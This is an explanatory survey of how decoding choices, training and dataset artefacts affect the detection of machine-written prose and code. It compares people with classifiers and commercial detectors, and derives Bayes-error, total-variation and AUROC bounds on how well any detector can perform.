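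Developers therefore usually restrict the choice. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature T below 1 favours likely tokens without excluding any. All three can remove the odd words that readers notice. But people often choose unlikely words for good reasons, and a text with too few of them is statistically unusual.

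Ippolito and colleagues first clearly demonstrated this trade-off. They used three methods to generate passages with GPT-2, 250,000 per method, and trained a separate classifier for each method, based on Google's language model BERT. The human passages came from the same kind of web pages that GPT-2 had learned from, which made it harder for the classifiers to rely on differences in genre. Crowd workers scored around 50% even on the longest passages, so the researchers also tested university students who had first discussed ten examples as a group. The table gives the results for passages of 192 tokens.

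| Decoding method | BERT accuracy | BERT AUROC | Word counts only, accuracy | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88% | 0.99 | 79% | 64% |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 81% | 0.89 | 60% | 77% |
| No restriction | 79% | 0.92 | 59% | 71% |

Top-k text was the hardest for the students to detect and the easiest for BERT. Even a classifier that only counted tokens did well on it. Just 500 different tokens accounted for 80% of the first tokens in top-k passages, compared with at least 1,100 for human writing and for each of the other two methods.

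The evidence for a steady trade-off is weaker. Top-p excludes fewer tokens than top-k but more than unrestricted sampling, yet the students scored highest on top-p text and BERT's AUROC was lowest on it. The students saw only 50 generated passages per method, so the six-point gap between top-p and unrestricted sampling could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gap between top-k and top-p is more convincing.

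The classifiers, like human readers, were more accurate on longer passages. On top-p and unrestricted text, accuracy rose from about 55% for the shortest passages to 81% for the longest. On top-k text, it passed 80% with only 16 tokens. These figures are for passages that GPT-2 generated without a prompt, which makes top-k text artificially easy to detect because its first token is always one of the same 40. BERT was right about 90% of the time with just two tokens, but its accuracy fell to about 65% when the researchers supplied a human-written first token.

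The traces also depend on the sampling method. A classifier trained on top-k text scored 44% on unrestricted text, and one trained on unrestricted text scored 48% on top-k text. Unrestricted sampling produces too many surprising words and top-k sampling produces too few, so a rule that works for one can fail on the other. The classifier trained on top-p text scored at least 78% on text from all three sampling methods.

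### Words that a model cannot choose

In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how many human word choices these restrictions rule out. They used five open models to rank every possible next token at each position in human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles. At most positions, the writer's choice ranked first or second. But about 18% of the human tokens ranked outside the top ten, 8% ranked outside the top 50, and 8% would have been impossible under top-p sampling with p = 0.9. In a separate test on GPT-2 models, allowing only the ten top-ranked tokens excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

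A detector that knew the exact model, prompt and cut-off could be certain that the model had not written a passage if it found a single token that the cut-off excludes. If each token in a human text has an 8% chance of being excluded, and the chances are independent, only about one 192-token passage in nine million would contain no excluded tokens. Exclusions may well cluster, which would make such passages more common. Ordinary detectors also don't know the exact model, prompt and cut-off.

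Detectors can do well with very few statistics. Garcés Arias and colleagues reduced each text to two numbers, its average predictability to a language model and the variety of its word sequences. A naive Bayes classifier reached a mean AUROC of 0.972 across more than a thousand combinations of model, genre and setting, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.974. With only two features, naive Bayes's assumption that features are independent made almost no difference to performance.

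Looser cut-offs made the text harder to detect. Raising k from 1 to 15 lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.924. To test whether the excluded tokens were responsible, the researchers tried sampling rules that drop only tokens below a minimum probability and so exclude fewer of the tokens humans choose. For Qwen2-7B, the loosest of these rules cut the share of excluded human tokens from 9.2% to 4.1% and lowered the AUROC by 0.14. For GPT2-XL, a similar rule cut the share from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the random forest detected the text slightly better. The excluded tokens are therefore probably part of the explanation, but not all of it.

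Restricting a model to likely words doesn't always make its text read better. Beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, was the easiest method to detect. People also rated its output lowest for quality, at 2.0 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for human text.

### The same detector under different settings

Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, show how much a detector's score can depend on the decoding method. They used Llama-3.2-3B to generate counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 decoding settings, and tested detectors including Binoculars. The table also gives the perplexity of the text generated under each setting, a measure of how surprising the text is to a language model. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.

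| Setting | Perplexity | Binoculars AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 3 | 0.993 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11 | 0.945 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.020 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5 | 0.992 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 74 | 0.636 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 10 | 0.973 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.071 |

A repetition penalty makes tokens less likely to appear again. With this penalty, or at a temperature of 1.1, Binoculars scored nearly every machine text as more human than the human texts, because it scores surprising text as human. An AUROC of 0.02 still means the scores separate the two classes almost perfectly. Reversing them would give 0.98, but a user who doesn't know the generation settings can't know when to reverse them. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to flag texts with unusually high scores. At high temperatures, much of the text is nonsense, so a reader often wouldn't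 need a detector.

A score near 0.5 is the real failure, because the detector can hardly separate the classes in either direction. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, scored 0.44 on text with the mildest repetition penalty. That text still contained detectable traces of machine generation, since a classifier trained on a mixture of all the settings was at least 95% accurate on each. However, some of that accuracy came from recognising the collection's human texts. The classifier's average accuracy fell to 72% when the researchers replaced the human test texts with news articles from another source.

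Simple measures of predictability may also work less well on text from newer models. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports that a detector based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.94 on news text written by the 2022 model OPT-2.7B at a temperature of 0.7. On stories written by GPT-5-chat at the same temperature, its AUROC was 0.67. The genre also changed, so the newer model may not account for the whole drop.

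### Traces from training

Sampling restrictions can't be the only source of traces, since BERT was right 79% of the time on text that GPT-2 produced without them. A model's probabilities also differ from people's habits, and training can give each model distinctive patterns.

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It still reached 88.9% when the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so word choice alone carried most of the information. Shuffling the letters as well reduced accuracy to 39.1%. A classifier could barely tell which of two sampling methods a single Llama model had used, with accuracies between 50% and 60%. Sampling may still leave traces, since different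 methods can leave the same ones, but the differences between models were clearly much larger.

Further training on instructions and human preferences may add to these habits. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested three versions of a Llama model on general instructions. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.68 for the original model, 0.80 after training on example answers and 0.91 after training on preferences. However, the model's answers also became much longer, which makes detection easier, and they differed in subject from the human texts, which were answers to biomedical questions. On Stack Exchange questions, where the human answers came from the same site, the AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.84 with further training.

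*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that one detector, trained on text from eight model variants, performed well on text from all eight. The paper suggests that further training narrows the range of patterns in a model's output, although text from the untuned model was also easy to detect.

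## When people and classifiers can be compared fairly

A classifier can outscore people by using traces they don't notice, but its lead could also come from more practice, extra information or a flaw in the test. A higher score alone therefore doesn't prove that it detects better than people can. To show that, a comparison must give the classifier and the people the same items, the same information and comparable preparation. It must also use the same operating point (the balance between catching machine-written items and wrongly flagging human ones) and the same unit for both, either a single judge or a vote.

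### What has to match

Some texts are much harder to judge than others, so people and classifiers should judge the same ones, or at least random samples from the same collection. They should also have the same information. A classifier that reads a file directly can use trailing spaces, which are invisible to someone reading the same code in an online form. Sometimes people have more information, like the teachers who knew what their class had covered.

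Preparation is harder to equalise because programmers have already read a lot of code, and many detectors are built on language models trained on a lot of it. But researchers can control how many labelled examples from the test source each side gets beforehand.

People can look worse than they are when they are compared with a classifier at a different operating point. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a Japanese web survey by Zaitsu and colleagues in which participants correctly identified human text 31.5% of the time, while a statistical method reached 99.8% accuracy on the same material. The 31.5% covers only human texts, so it may reflect a tendency to suspect AI more than an inability to tell the two apart. It is better to compare true positive rates at the same false positive rate. The teachers in British Columbia caught 69% of ChatGPT's solutions and wrongly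 flagged 22% of their students', so a classifier compared with them should use a threshold that also flags 22% of the students' work.

Papers often compare the average person with the best of many classifiers. If 20 people guess on 20 items each, they will average 50%, but the best of them will typically score about 70% by luck. Researchers therefore have to retest the best person on new items to find out how good that person is. The best classifier also needs to be retested, although luck matters less when the test set contains thousands of items.

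### Two code experiments

Oedingen and colleagues trained their classifiers on roughly 25,000 labelled pieces of code, and the best one was 98.3% accurate. Their 20 human judges, who averaged 48.7%, saw no labelled examples. Xu and colleagues trained their classifier, CodeGPTSensor, on about 460,000 labelled Python functions and 356,000 labelled Java functions. It was 99.2% accurate on Python and 96.7% on Java, while the developers, who also saw no labelled examples, scored 50% on both.

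| | Oedingen and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Same collection, but 20 per judge and about 6,300 for the classifiers | Same collection, but 20 per developer and tens of thousands for the classifier |
| Information | Classifiers could use spacing that is invisible on a screen | Highest scores are for code with comments, which the developers did not see |
| Labelled examples | None for people, about 25,000 for classifiers | None for people, hundreds of thousands for the classifier |
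| Operating point | Each judge's own, against a fixed threshold | Each developer's own, against a fixed threshold |
| Unit | Average person, against the best of many classifiers | Average person, against the best of many classifiers |

Most of these mismatches can't explain a gap of almost 50 points. CodeGPTSensor still scored 97.3% on Python and 96.4% on Java without comments, and these are the scores to compare with the developers' 50%. The operating point also hardly matters, because the judges' sensitivity was close to zero in both experiments.

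Xu and colleagues' results show that preparation matters. They also tested ready-made detectors that had never trained on their collection, including two commercial tools, Writer and ZeroGPT. These scored between 47% and 57% on code without comments. GPT-4, asked directly whether a model had written each function, scored 52% on 100 Python functions and 50% on 100 Java functions. Oedingen and colleagues cite a similar result from Pan and colleagues, who tested five text detectors on code and found accuracies of 50–60%.

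Three of the ready-made detectors were versions of the same language model, RoBERTa. On Python code without comments, they scored 47–55% before further training and 95–96% after training on a great many labelled functions from the collection. Developers without labelled examples also scored about 50%. Neither paper tested developers who had studied labelled examples, which is the result most needed for a fair comparison.

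People can't study as many examples as the classifier trained on. At one minute each, the 460,000 Python functions would take a person about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. Researchers could instead limit the classifier to as many examples as a person can study. These experiments show that a classifier with extensive training beats programmers with none, but not which would learn more from the same hundred examples.

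### How a test can inflate a classifier's score

The trained classifiers' scores may be too high. Most of Oedingen and colleagues' models gained four points when the training and test data shared programming problems. That is a large gain near the top of the scale, where going from 94% to 98% removes two thirds of the errors. Their final results avoid this overlap, but they point out that an earlier study by Hoq and colleagues, with accuracies of 90–95%, used only ten problems with 300 ChatGPT solutions each. A random split of that data would put solutions to every problem in both the training and test sets.

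Xu and colleagues split their function pairs at random, so functions from one software project could also end up in both the training and test sets. They later tested CodeGPTSensor on 376 pairs from three Java projects created after 2022, and its accuracy was about 82%. The new projects may not be the only reason for the drop, because this time the researchers gave ChatGPT the first line of each function, including its name, so naming no longer differed between the human and ChatGPT code.

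Formatting helped the classifiers too. When Oedingen and colleagues gave all the code the same layout, their best model's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.0%, about three and a half times as many errors. The accuracy of a classifier that used only seven layout measurements, such as the number of empty lines and the longest line, fell from 88.5% to 80.3%. Some of the layout differences between the human and ChatGPT code may reflect how programmers and ChatGPT usually write code, but others may be artefacts of the websites that supplied the human code and would disappear with a different source.

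In prose, a test can measure almost nothing but artefacts. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, examined ten collections of scientific abstracts, introductions and peer reviews. They trained a simple classifier on 27 superficial features, including sentence length, punctuation and line breaks, but not the words themselves. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was between 0.833 and 0.997. On equal numbers of human and machine texts, coin flips would score about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time would score 0.33.

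The simple classifier scored between 0.951 and 0.997 on three collections of abstracts from a preprint server. The human abstracts still had the line breaks of their source files, about every 76 characters, while the generated ones were mostly a single block. In two of the collections, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with about 2% of the generated ones. A program that only looked for a double space would be about 99% accurate on one of those two. After Voznyuk and Grabovoy removed the formatting differences, the simple classifier's scores on the three collections fell to between 0.73 and 0.75. One of these collections belongs to *M4*, the benchmark on which a trained classifier outscored six people.

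The other seven collections barely changed, so a high score is not always due to formatting. GPT's computer science and physics abstracts, for example, had no such artefact but were still almost perfectly separable by their vocabulary. That seems to be a real difference in style, which a reader could in principle learn.

A detector can also carry a formatting bias from its earlier training. Voznyuk and Grabovoy gave machine-written abstracts the line breaks, spacing and punctuation style of human ones without changing a word. They tested a public detector that had not trained on these collections. The edit reversed 42–58% of its correct "machine" verdicts, after subtracting the reversals caused by a control edit. (The paper's abstract gives 20–27%, but in the results that range is the average fall in the detector's 0-to-1 score.) The detector had recognised fewer than half of the machine-written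 abstracts before the edit, so the reversals affected only a minority of them. Another public detector, RADAR, showed almost no change in its average score on the same abstracts.

Not every detector can use this cue. RoBERTa receives line breaks in its input, and after training on these abstracts it scored at least 0.995. DeBERTa, a similar model, discards them before processing and scored 0.69 to 0.77. This gap is very weak evidence of how well either model recognises machine writing. Like DeBERTa, most people would judge the text without this cue, since few would treat the width of a text column as evidence of who wrote it.

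Kirichenko found an even more basic problem in a collection of 1,882 Russian documents. Four language models had written 1,079 of them, and the rest were human texts published before 2022. A classifier that received only the name of each document's source, and none of its text, had a median AUROC of 1.0, meaning it typically ranked the documents perfectly. It could do this because no source contained both human and machine texts. The classifier would still be useless for deciding whom to accuse, because at its usual threshold it typically flagged every human text from sources it had not seen before.

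Kirichenko also trained classifiers on 22 features of style, and their decisions could change after edits that no reader would consider relevant. In one machine-written document, removing the markers for bold type left the text identical once the software had stripped out all formatting. But without the markers, the software counted some lines as ordinary prose instead of headings. The estimated probability of machine authorship fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six classifiers that could judge the document. This was an extreme case, picked from the least stable results, and removing such markers flipped only about 2% of decisions overall. Lengthening texts by repeating sentences flipped many more, 109 of 464, always from "machine" to "human", although a human reader would probably find the repetition suspicious.

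### Detectors outside their training data

A detector that relies on an artefact will do badly once the artefact is gone. Voznyuk and Grabovoy took RoBERTa models trained on the three sets of abstracts with telltale line breaks and tested them on four collections without those breaks. The models scored 0.33, the score a model would get by giving every text the same answer. Removing the formatting differences before training raised this to 0.65. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on. Real differences in subject, genre or programming language can cause the same kind of failure.

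Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such shifts on code using *AICD Bench*, a benchmark of about two million pieces of code in nine programming languages, including output from 77 models. For the basic task of separating human from machine code, they trained detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++. They then tested the detectors on other languages and on other kinds of code, such as research code and general-purpose software.

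| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar kind, familiar language | 0.63 |
| Familiar kind, new language | 0.42 |
| New kind, familiar language | 0.20 |
| New kind, new language | 0.21 |

These averages include some weak detectors, but even the best trained one scored 0.43 over the whole test, slightly less than random answers (0.46). The random and constant-answer baselines imply that about 78% of the test items belonged to one class. A detector that always chose the rarer class would get an F1 of 0.36 for that class and zero for the other, which averages 0.18. Six of the trained detectors scored exactly 0.18, so they apparently gave every item that label.

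Orel and colleagues found that the neural detectors relied too much on the standard templates of competition code, such as "class Solution". Every item that all the detectors got wrong was human code that they labelled as AI. Given this reliance on templates, the 98.3% that Oedingen and colleagues reported gives little reason to expect a similar score on students' coursework, because they trained and tested on the same kind of code, in the same language, from the same model.

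Training on the wrong kind of code can be worse than no training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to reason step by step but given no labelled examples, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample of the test, which is poor but well above every detector trained for the task. A programmer who has worked with many kinds of software might also cope better with the change than a classifier that has seen only competition code, though Orel and colleagues did not test people.

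Commercial text detectors are much more reliable. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, along with an open-source detector based on RoBERTa. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were almost zero on medium and long passages by four leading models, and generally below 1% on short ones. GPTZero and Originality.ai also did well on longer texts. Chicago Booth reports that all three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and that the open-source detector was often close to guessing.

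The ranking became clearer when the AI text was rewritten with StealthGPT, a tool for avoiding detection. GPTZero then missed around half or more of the AI passages in most genres, while Pangram still missed few. Jabarian and Imas also judged detectors by "policy caps", setting the highest acceptable error rate first and then checking what a detector could still do. Kirichenko notes that only one of the four detectors still worked with a cap of 0.5% on false positives. The same approach would suit comparisons with people, because a school could state how many false accusations it would accept before it looked at the scores of either the people or the detector.

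Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested whether the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors could detect imitations of particular authors. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each saw five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style. For comparison, the models also wrote about the same topics from a short, plain prompt.

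| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only one of the 99 fiction imitations by the three models. Part of its error rate comes from the scoring, because Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. If "mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram missed 6% of all imitations and GPTZero 9%.

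If the 495 passages were independent, zero false positives would still be compatible with a true rate as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% level. Even this test is therefore slightly too small to show that a detector meets a 0.5% cap. The passages also weren't fully independent, since each author contributed five. A human reader would have to judge about 600 human-written texts without error to show that they meet the same cap, far more than anyone judged in the experiments described so far.

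### What a person and a tool would each do today

A school choosing between a teacher's judgement and a commercial detector needs to know how well each would perform as they are now. A comparison can show this even though the detector trained on millions of texts and the teacher on none.

This is a good defence of unequal comparisons, but it holds only if the tool is one that people can use, the person is someone who would make the decision, and the material resembles what they will see. Xu and colleagues' trained classifier doesn't meet these conditions, because they built it for their own collection and tested it mostly on code from that collection. The commercial tools in their experiment do meet them, and scored between 47% and 57% on the code without comments, compared with 50% for the developers. On the practical question, then, the tools and the developers were nearly tied, and neither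 group was useful.

In practice, the best tools detect machine-generated prose better than untrained readers do. Untrained readers were about 59% accurate in *TURING*, while Pangram caught 90% of the style imitations in Epoch AI's test without flagging any human passage. The tests used different texts, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tools have no clear advantage over experienced readers, since several of the freelancers in Russell and colleagues' experiment matched or beat GPTZero on the same articles.

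The choice of tool matters as much as the choice of reader. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human-written texts, while some other tools misclassified every one. A publisher who chose one of those other tools because "detectors beat people" would do worse than chance on human-written texts. The test also provides little evidence of how much AI text the successful tools would miss, which a publisher would need to know.

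A comparison of today's tools and readers will also go out of date. A university can't use it to decide whether to buy a detector or train its staff, because that decision depends on what the staff could learn.

### A fairer experiment

A fair comparison of programmers and classifiers could start with new programming tasks. Code from before ChatGPT is certainly human, but outdated libraries could give it away. Researchers could instead pay programmers to solve the new tasks under observation and have several current models solve the same ones. They would run all the code through the same formatter and either show the comments to both programmers and classifiers or remove them for both.

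Before involving any judges, the researchers would train a simple classifier on superficial features, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend for every new dataset. If it scored well, they would have to find out why. They would need to fix a difference in line endings, but a preference for longer variable names would be a legitimate cue.

Next, 30 programmers would judge some of the code without preparation, then study 100 labelled examples with feedback. The classifiers would train on the same 100 examples. Testing the programmers and classifiers after 0, 20 and 100 examples would show how quickly each improves. The practice and test items would come from different tasks and programmers, and a second test would use another kind of software and a model that neither group had seen. The researchers could also report results for a fully trained classifier and a commercial tool, but separately and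 with the amount of training stated.

In the main test, every person and classifier would rate the same 100 new items, 50 written by humans and 50 by machines, on a scale from "certainly human" to "certainly machine". The researchers could calculate an AUROC for each person and each classifier. They could also set each classifier's threshold to match a person's false positive rate and compare how much machine-generated code each caught. They would compare individuals with single classifiers, and votes of five people with votes of five classifiers. They would use a separate set of items to identify the best person and the best classifier.

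If people improved about as fast as the classifiers over the first 100 examples, most of the gap in the published code experiments would probably be due to the amount of training. If the classifiers improved and the people stayed near 50%, that would be much better evidence that people can't easily learn to see the remaining differences.

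## The Bayes-optimal classifier and the least possible error

Even a fair experiment compares only existing detectors. If the best programmer and the best classifier both scored 70%, they might be missing cues, or the code they misclassified might look the same whoever wrote it. The reference point for telling these cases apart is the Bayes-optimal classifier, a hypothetical detector that uses the true base rate and the exact probability that each source produces a given sample. Its error rate is called the Bayes error.

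### Choosing the likelier source

Suppose that people and a model can produce only four texts, with these probabilities:

| Text | Probability if a person writes | Probability if the model writes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Text D's likelihood ratio of 4 means that the model is four times as likely as a person to produce it.

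Let h(x) be the probability that a person writes text x, m(x) the probability that the model writes it, and b the base rate of model text. The next item is text x from the model with probability b × m(x), and text x from a person with probability (1 − b) × h(x). The optimal rule chooses the source with the larger of these two probabilities.

If half of the items are model-written, the numbers for text A are 0.05 for the model and 0.20 for a person, so the rule labels it "human". It also labels text B "human", and it labels C and D "model". Its probability of being right is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.20, or 70%.

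To see why nothing can do better, take any other detector, including one that sometimes flips a coin. Let d(x) be the probability that it answers "model" when it sees text x. It makes an error if it answers "model" and a person wrote the text, or if it answers "human" and the model wrote it. Text x therefore adds this much to its error rate:

d(x) × (1 − b) × h(x) + [1 − d(x)] × b × m(x)

This is a weighted average of (1 − b) × h(x) and b × m(x), and a weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of its two parts. The optimal rule always gets the smaller part, because it sets d(x) to 0 when the human number is larger and to 1 when the model's is. (Ties can go either way.) No detector can beat it on any single text, so none can beat it overall:

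Bayes error = sum over all texts of min[(1 − b) × h(x), b × m(x)]

In the example, this is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30.

The proof also shows that guessing in proportion to the evidence cannot improve accuracy. When half of the items are model-written, a copy of text D has an 80% probability of coming from the model, so a reader might answer "model" 80% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching, and people often do it in prediction tasks. A reader who knew every probability in the table but guessed this way would be right only 60% of the time.

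Any particular 500-word essay has a minute probability under either source, but the rule needs only the ratio. It answers "model" when

m(x) / h(x) > (1 − b) / b

The naive Bayes classifier makes the same comparison with rough estimates in place of the true probabilities.

### Total variation distance

When the two sources are equally common, the Bayes error depends on a single number, the total variation distance (TV) between them. It is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

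TV = ½ × sum over all texts of |h(x) − m(x)|

In the example, TV is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text can come from both.

Schnell derives the connection from a fact about any two numbers p and q:

min(p, q) = ½ × (p + q − |p − q|)

The human probabilities add up to 1, and so do the model's. Applying this to every text and adding up the results therefore gives

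sum over all texts of min[h(x), m(x)] = 1 − TV

With equally common sources, the Bayes error is half of this sum:

Bayes error = ½ × (1 − TV)

best accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

A TV of 0.4 gives an error of 30% and an accuracy of 70%, as before.

TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Flagging texts C and D catches 70% of the model's texts and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones, a gap of 0.4. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, prove that no other choice has a larger gap. Their proof starts with all the texts that the model is at least as likely as a person to produce. Dropping a text from this set lowers the true positive rate at least as much as the false positive rate, and adding one raises the false positive rate more than the true positive rate. The false positive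 rate and the share of missed model texts therefore always add up to at least 1 − TV, whatever the base rate.

Some authors scale TV differently. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) uses a "variational divergence" that is twice TV and runs from 0 to 2, so it has to be halved for use in these formulas.

Perfect detection requires a TV of 1, which would mean that people never write anything the model might write. Similarly, Schnell points out that the probability that a model wrote a given text reaches 100% only if a person could not possibly have written it, and calls this "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose.

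### When model-written texts are rare

The TV formulas give the Bayes error only when the two sources are equally common. Suppose the model writes 10% of the texts. The model's numbers for A to D are then 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the human numbers are 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.09. The human number is larger every time, so the optimal rule labels every text as human. It is right 90% of the time but detects none of the model's texts.

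A detector that still flagged C and D would be right only 70% of the time, and people would have written 79% of the texts it flagged. At this base rate, the optimal rule flags a text only if its likelihood ratio is above 9, and the highest ratio in the example is 4.

| Base rate | Texts the optimal rule flags | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% |
| 30% | D | 25% |
| 50% | C, D | 30% |
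| 70% | B, C, D | 25% |
| 90% | All | 10% |

The Bayes error is lower at a base rate of 10% than at 50%, but the texts are no easier to tell apart. At 10%, always answering "human" without reading the text also gives 90% accuracy. At 50%, reading the text cuts the error from 50% to 30%. A Bayes error is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate.

The texts still provide evidence when model-written ones are rare. Text D raises the probability of a model author from 10% to 31% (0.04 divided by 0.13). The optimal rule still labels it "human" because that is the more likely answer and the rule counts all errors equally. Someone who considers a missed model text three times as bad as a false accusation should flag any text with a probability above 25%, which includes text D. A school that considers a false accusation nine times as bad as a miss should require 90%. In the example, the school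 would flag nothing even if the model wrote half of the texts.

Likelihood ratios also explain why Schnell's imaginary detector, with 95% sensitivity and specificity, is right in only 16% of its flags at a 1% base rate. Its flags have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, which raises the odds of machine authorship only from 1 to 99 to 19 to 99. Following the detector gives an error rate of 5%, while always answering "human" gives 1%, so anyone who only wanted to minimise errors would ignore it.

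Percentages from detectors need the same adjustment. Schnell describes an instructor whose software labels an essay "98% AI-generated". Suppose 98% is the correct probability in a collection with equal numbers of human and AI essays, so the odds are 49 to 1. In a class where AI wrote only 1% of the essays, the odds for the same essay are 49 to 99, and the probability is 33%. The 98% might also mean something else, such as the estimated share of sentences that look AI-written.

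### The best possible ROC curve

The Bayes error describes one way of setting the threshold, but a school may want to know how much machine-generated text a detector could catch without exceeding a certain false positive rate. In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved a lemma that answers this question. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* explains that, under the lemma, the best detector for any such cap flags the texts whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold.

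Suppose the school accepts a false positive rate of at most 10%. Flagging text D reaches that limit and catches 40% of the model's texts. Flagging text C half of the time also reaches it, but catches only 15%. The likelihood ratio is the share of the model's texts caught per unit of false positive rate, so under the lemma the best detector flags the texts with the highest ratio first and works down until it reaches the limit.

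| Texts flagged | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C, D | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| B, C, D | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

Straight lines connect the rows on the ROC curve, because a detector can reach the points between them by flagging a text only some of the time. The area under these lines is 0.75. According to *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, no score's ROC curve rises above the likelihood ratio's at any point, so 0.75 is the best possible AUROC in the example.

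This value doesn't depend on the base rate. It depends only on how a score ranks the texts, so a detector could have the best possible AUROC and still report badly wrong probabilities.

*Feature Cross Search via Submodular Optimization* (2021), a paper about choosing inputs for classifiers, gives an exact formula for the best AUROC. It uses the TV between two kinds of ordered pair, those with the model's text first and those with the human text first:

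best AUROC = ½ + ½ × TV(model–human pairs, human–model pairs)

In the example, the TV between the pairs is 0.5, which again gives a best AUROC of 0.75. The formula has the same form as the one for best accuracy because the best AUROC is the best accuracy in the side-by-side format. An ideal judge would classify 75% of the pairs correctly but only 70% of the single texts.

### An upper bound on AUROC

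Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived an upper bound on AUROC that requires only the TV between single texts. A detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV, and it can't exceed 1 either:

true positive rate ≤ min(false positive rate + TV, 1)

On a plot of the two rates, this ceiling starts at a height of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and then stays flat. The sloping part covers a width of 1 − TV and the flat part a width of TV. The area under the ceiling is therefore

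(1 − TV)²/2 + TV × (1 − TV) + TV

which simplifies to the bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.4, the bound is 0.82, but the best possible AUROC in the example is 0.75. The best detector's ROC curve reaches the ceiling on the true positive rate only at a false positive rate of 30%, where the true positive rate is 70%, and at the end point, where a detector flags everything. At a false positive rate of 10%, the ceiling is 50% and the best detector catches 40%. With no false positives, the ceiling is 40%, but the best detector catches nothing because people can write all four texts.

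Liu (2021), in *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve*, notes the known result that the slope of the best ROC curve at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the texts at that point's threshold. The bound is exact only if the curve goes straight up, then rises with a slope of 1, and then stays flat. These slopes mean that every text must be either impossible under one source or equally likely under both.

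Suppose people write text P with probability 0.4 and text Q with probability 0.6, while the model writes Q with probability 0.6 and R with probability 0.4. The TV is again 0.4 and the best accuracy is still 70%, but the best AUROC is now 0.82. Sadasivan and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that their bound can be exact.

Chakraborty and colleagues treat the bound as exact for every pair of sources, but the four-text example is a counterexample. Although they correctly prove that the likelihood-ratio rule minimizes the sum of error rates, that result concerns one threshold, and AUROC depends on all of them.

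The best AUROC can be anywhere from ½ × (1 + TV) up to the bound. For a TV of 0.4, that range is 0.70 to 0.82. A detector achieves the lower limit if it applies the optimal rule for equally common sources and gives one score to every text it flags and another to the rest. The lower limit also approaches 1 as TV does, so the error doesn't undermine their broader point that a large enough TV makes detection reliable.

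TV alone is also a poor guide to performance at a low false positive rate. The P, Q and R example has the same TV and the same best accuracy as the four-text example. But with a 1% cap on false positives, the best detector catches 41% of the model's texts in the P, Q and R example and only 4% in the four-text example.

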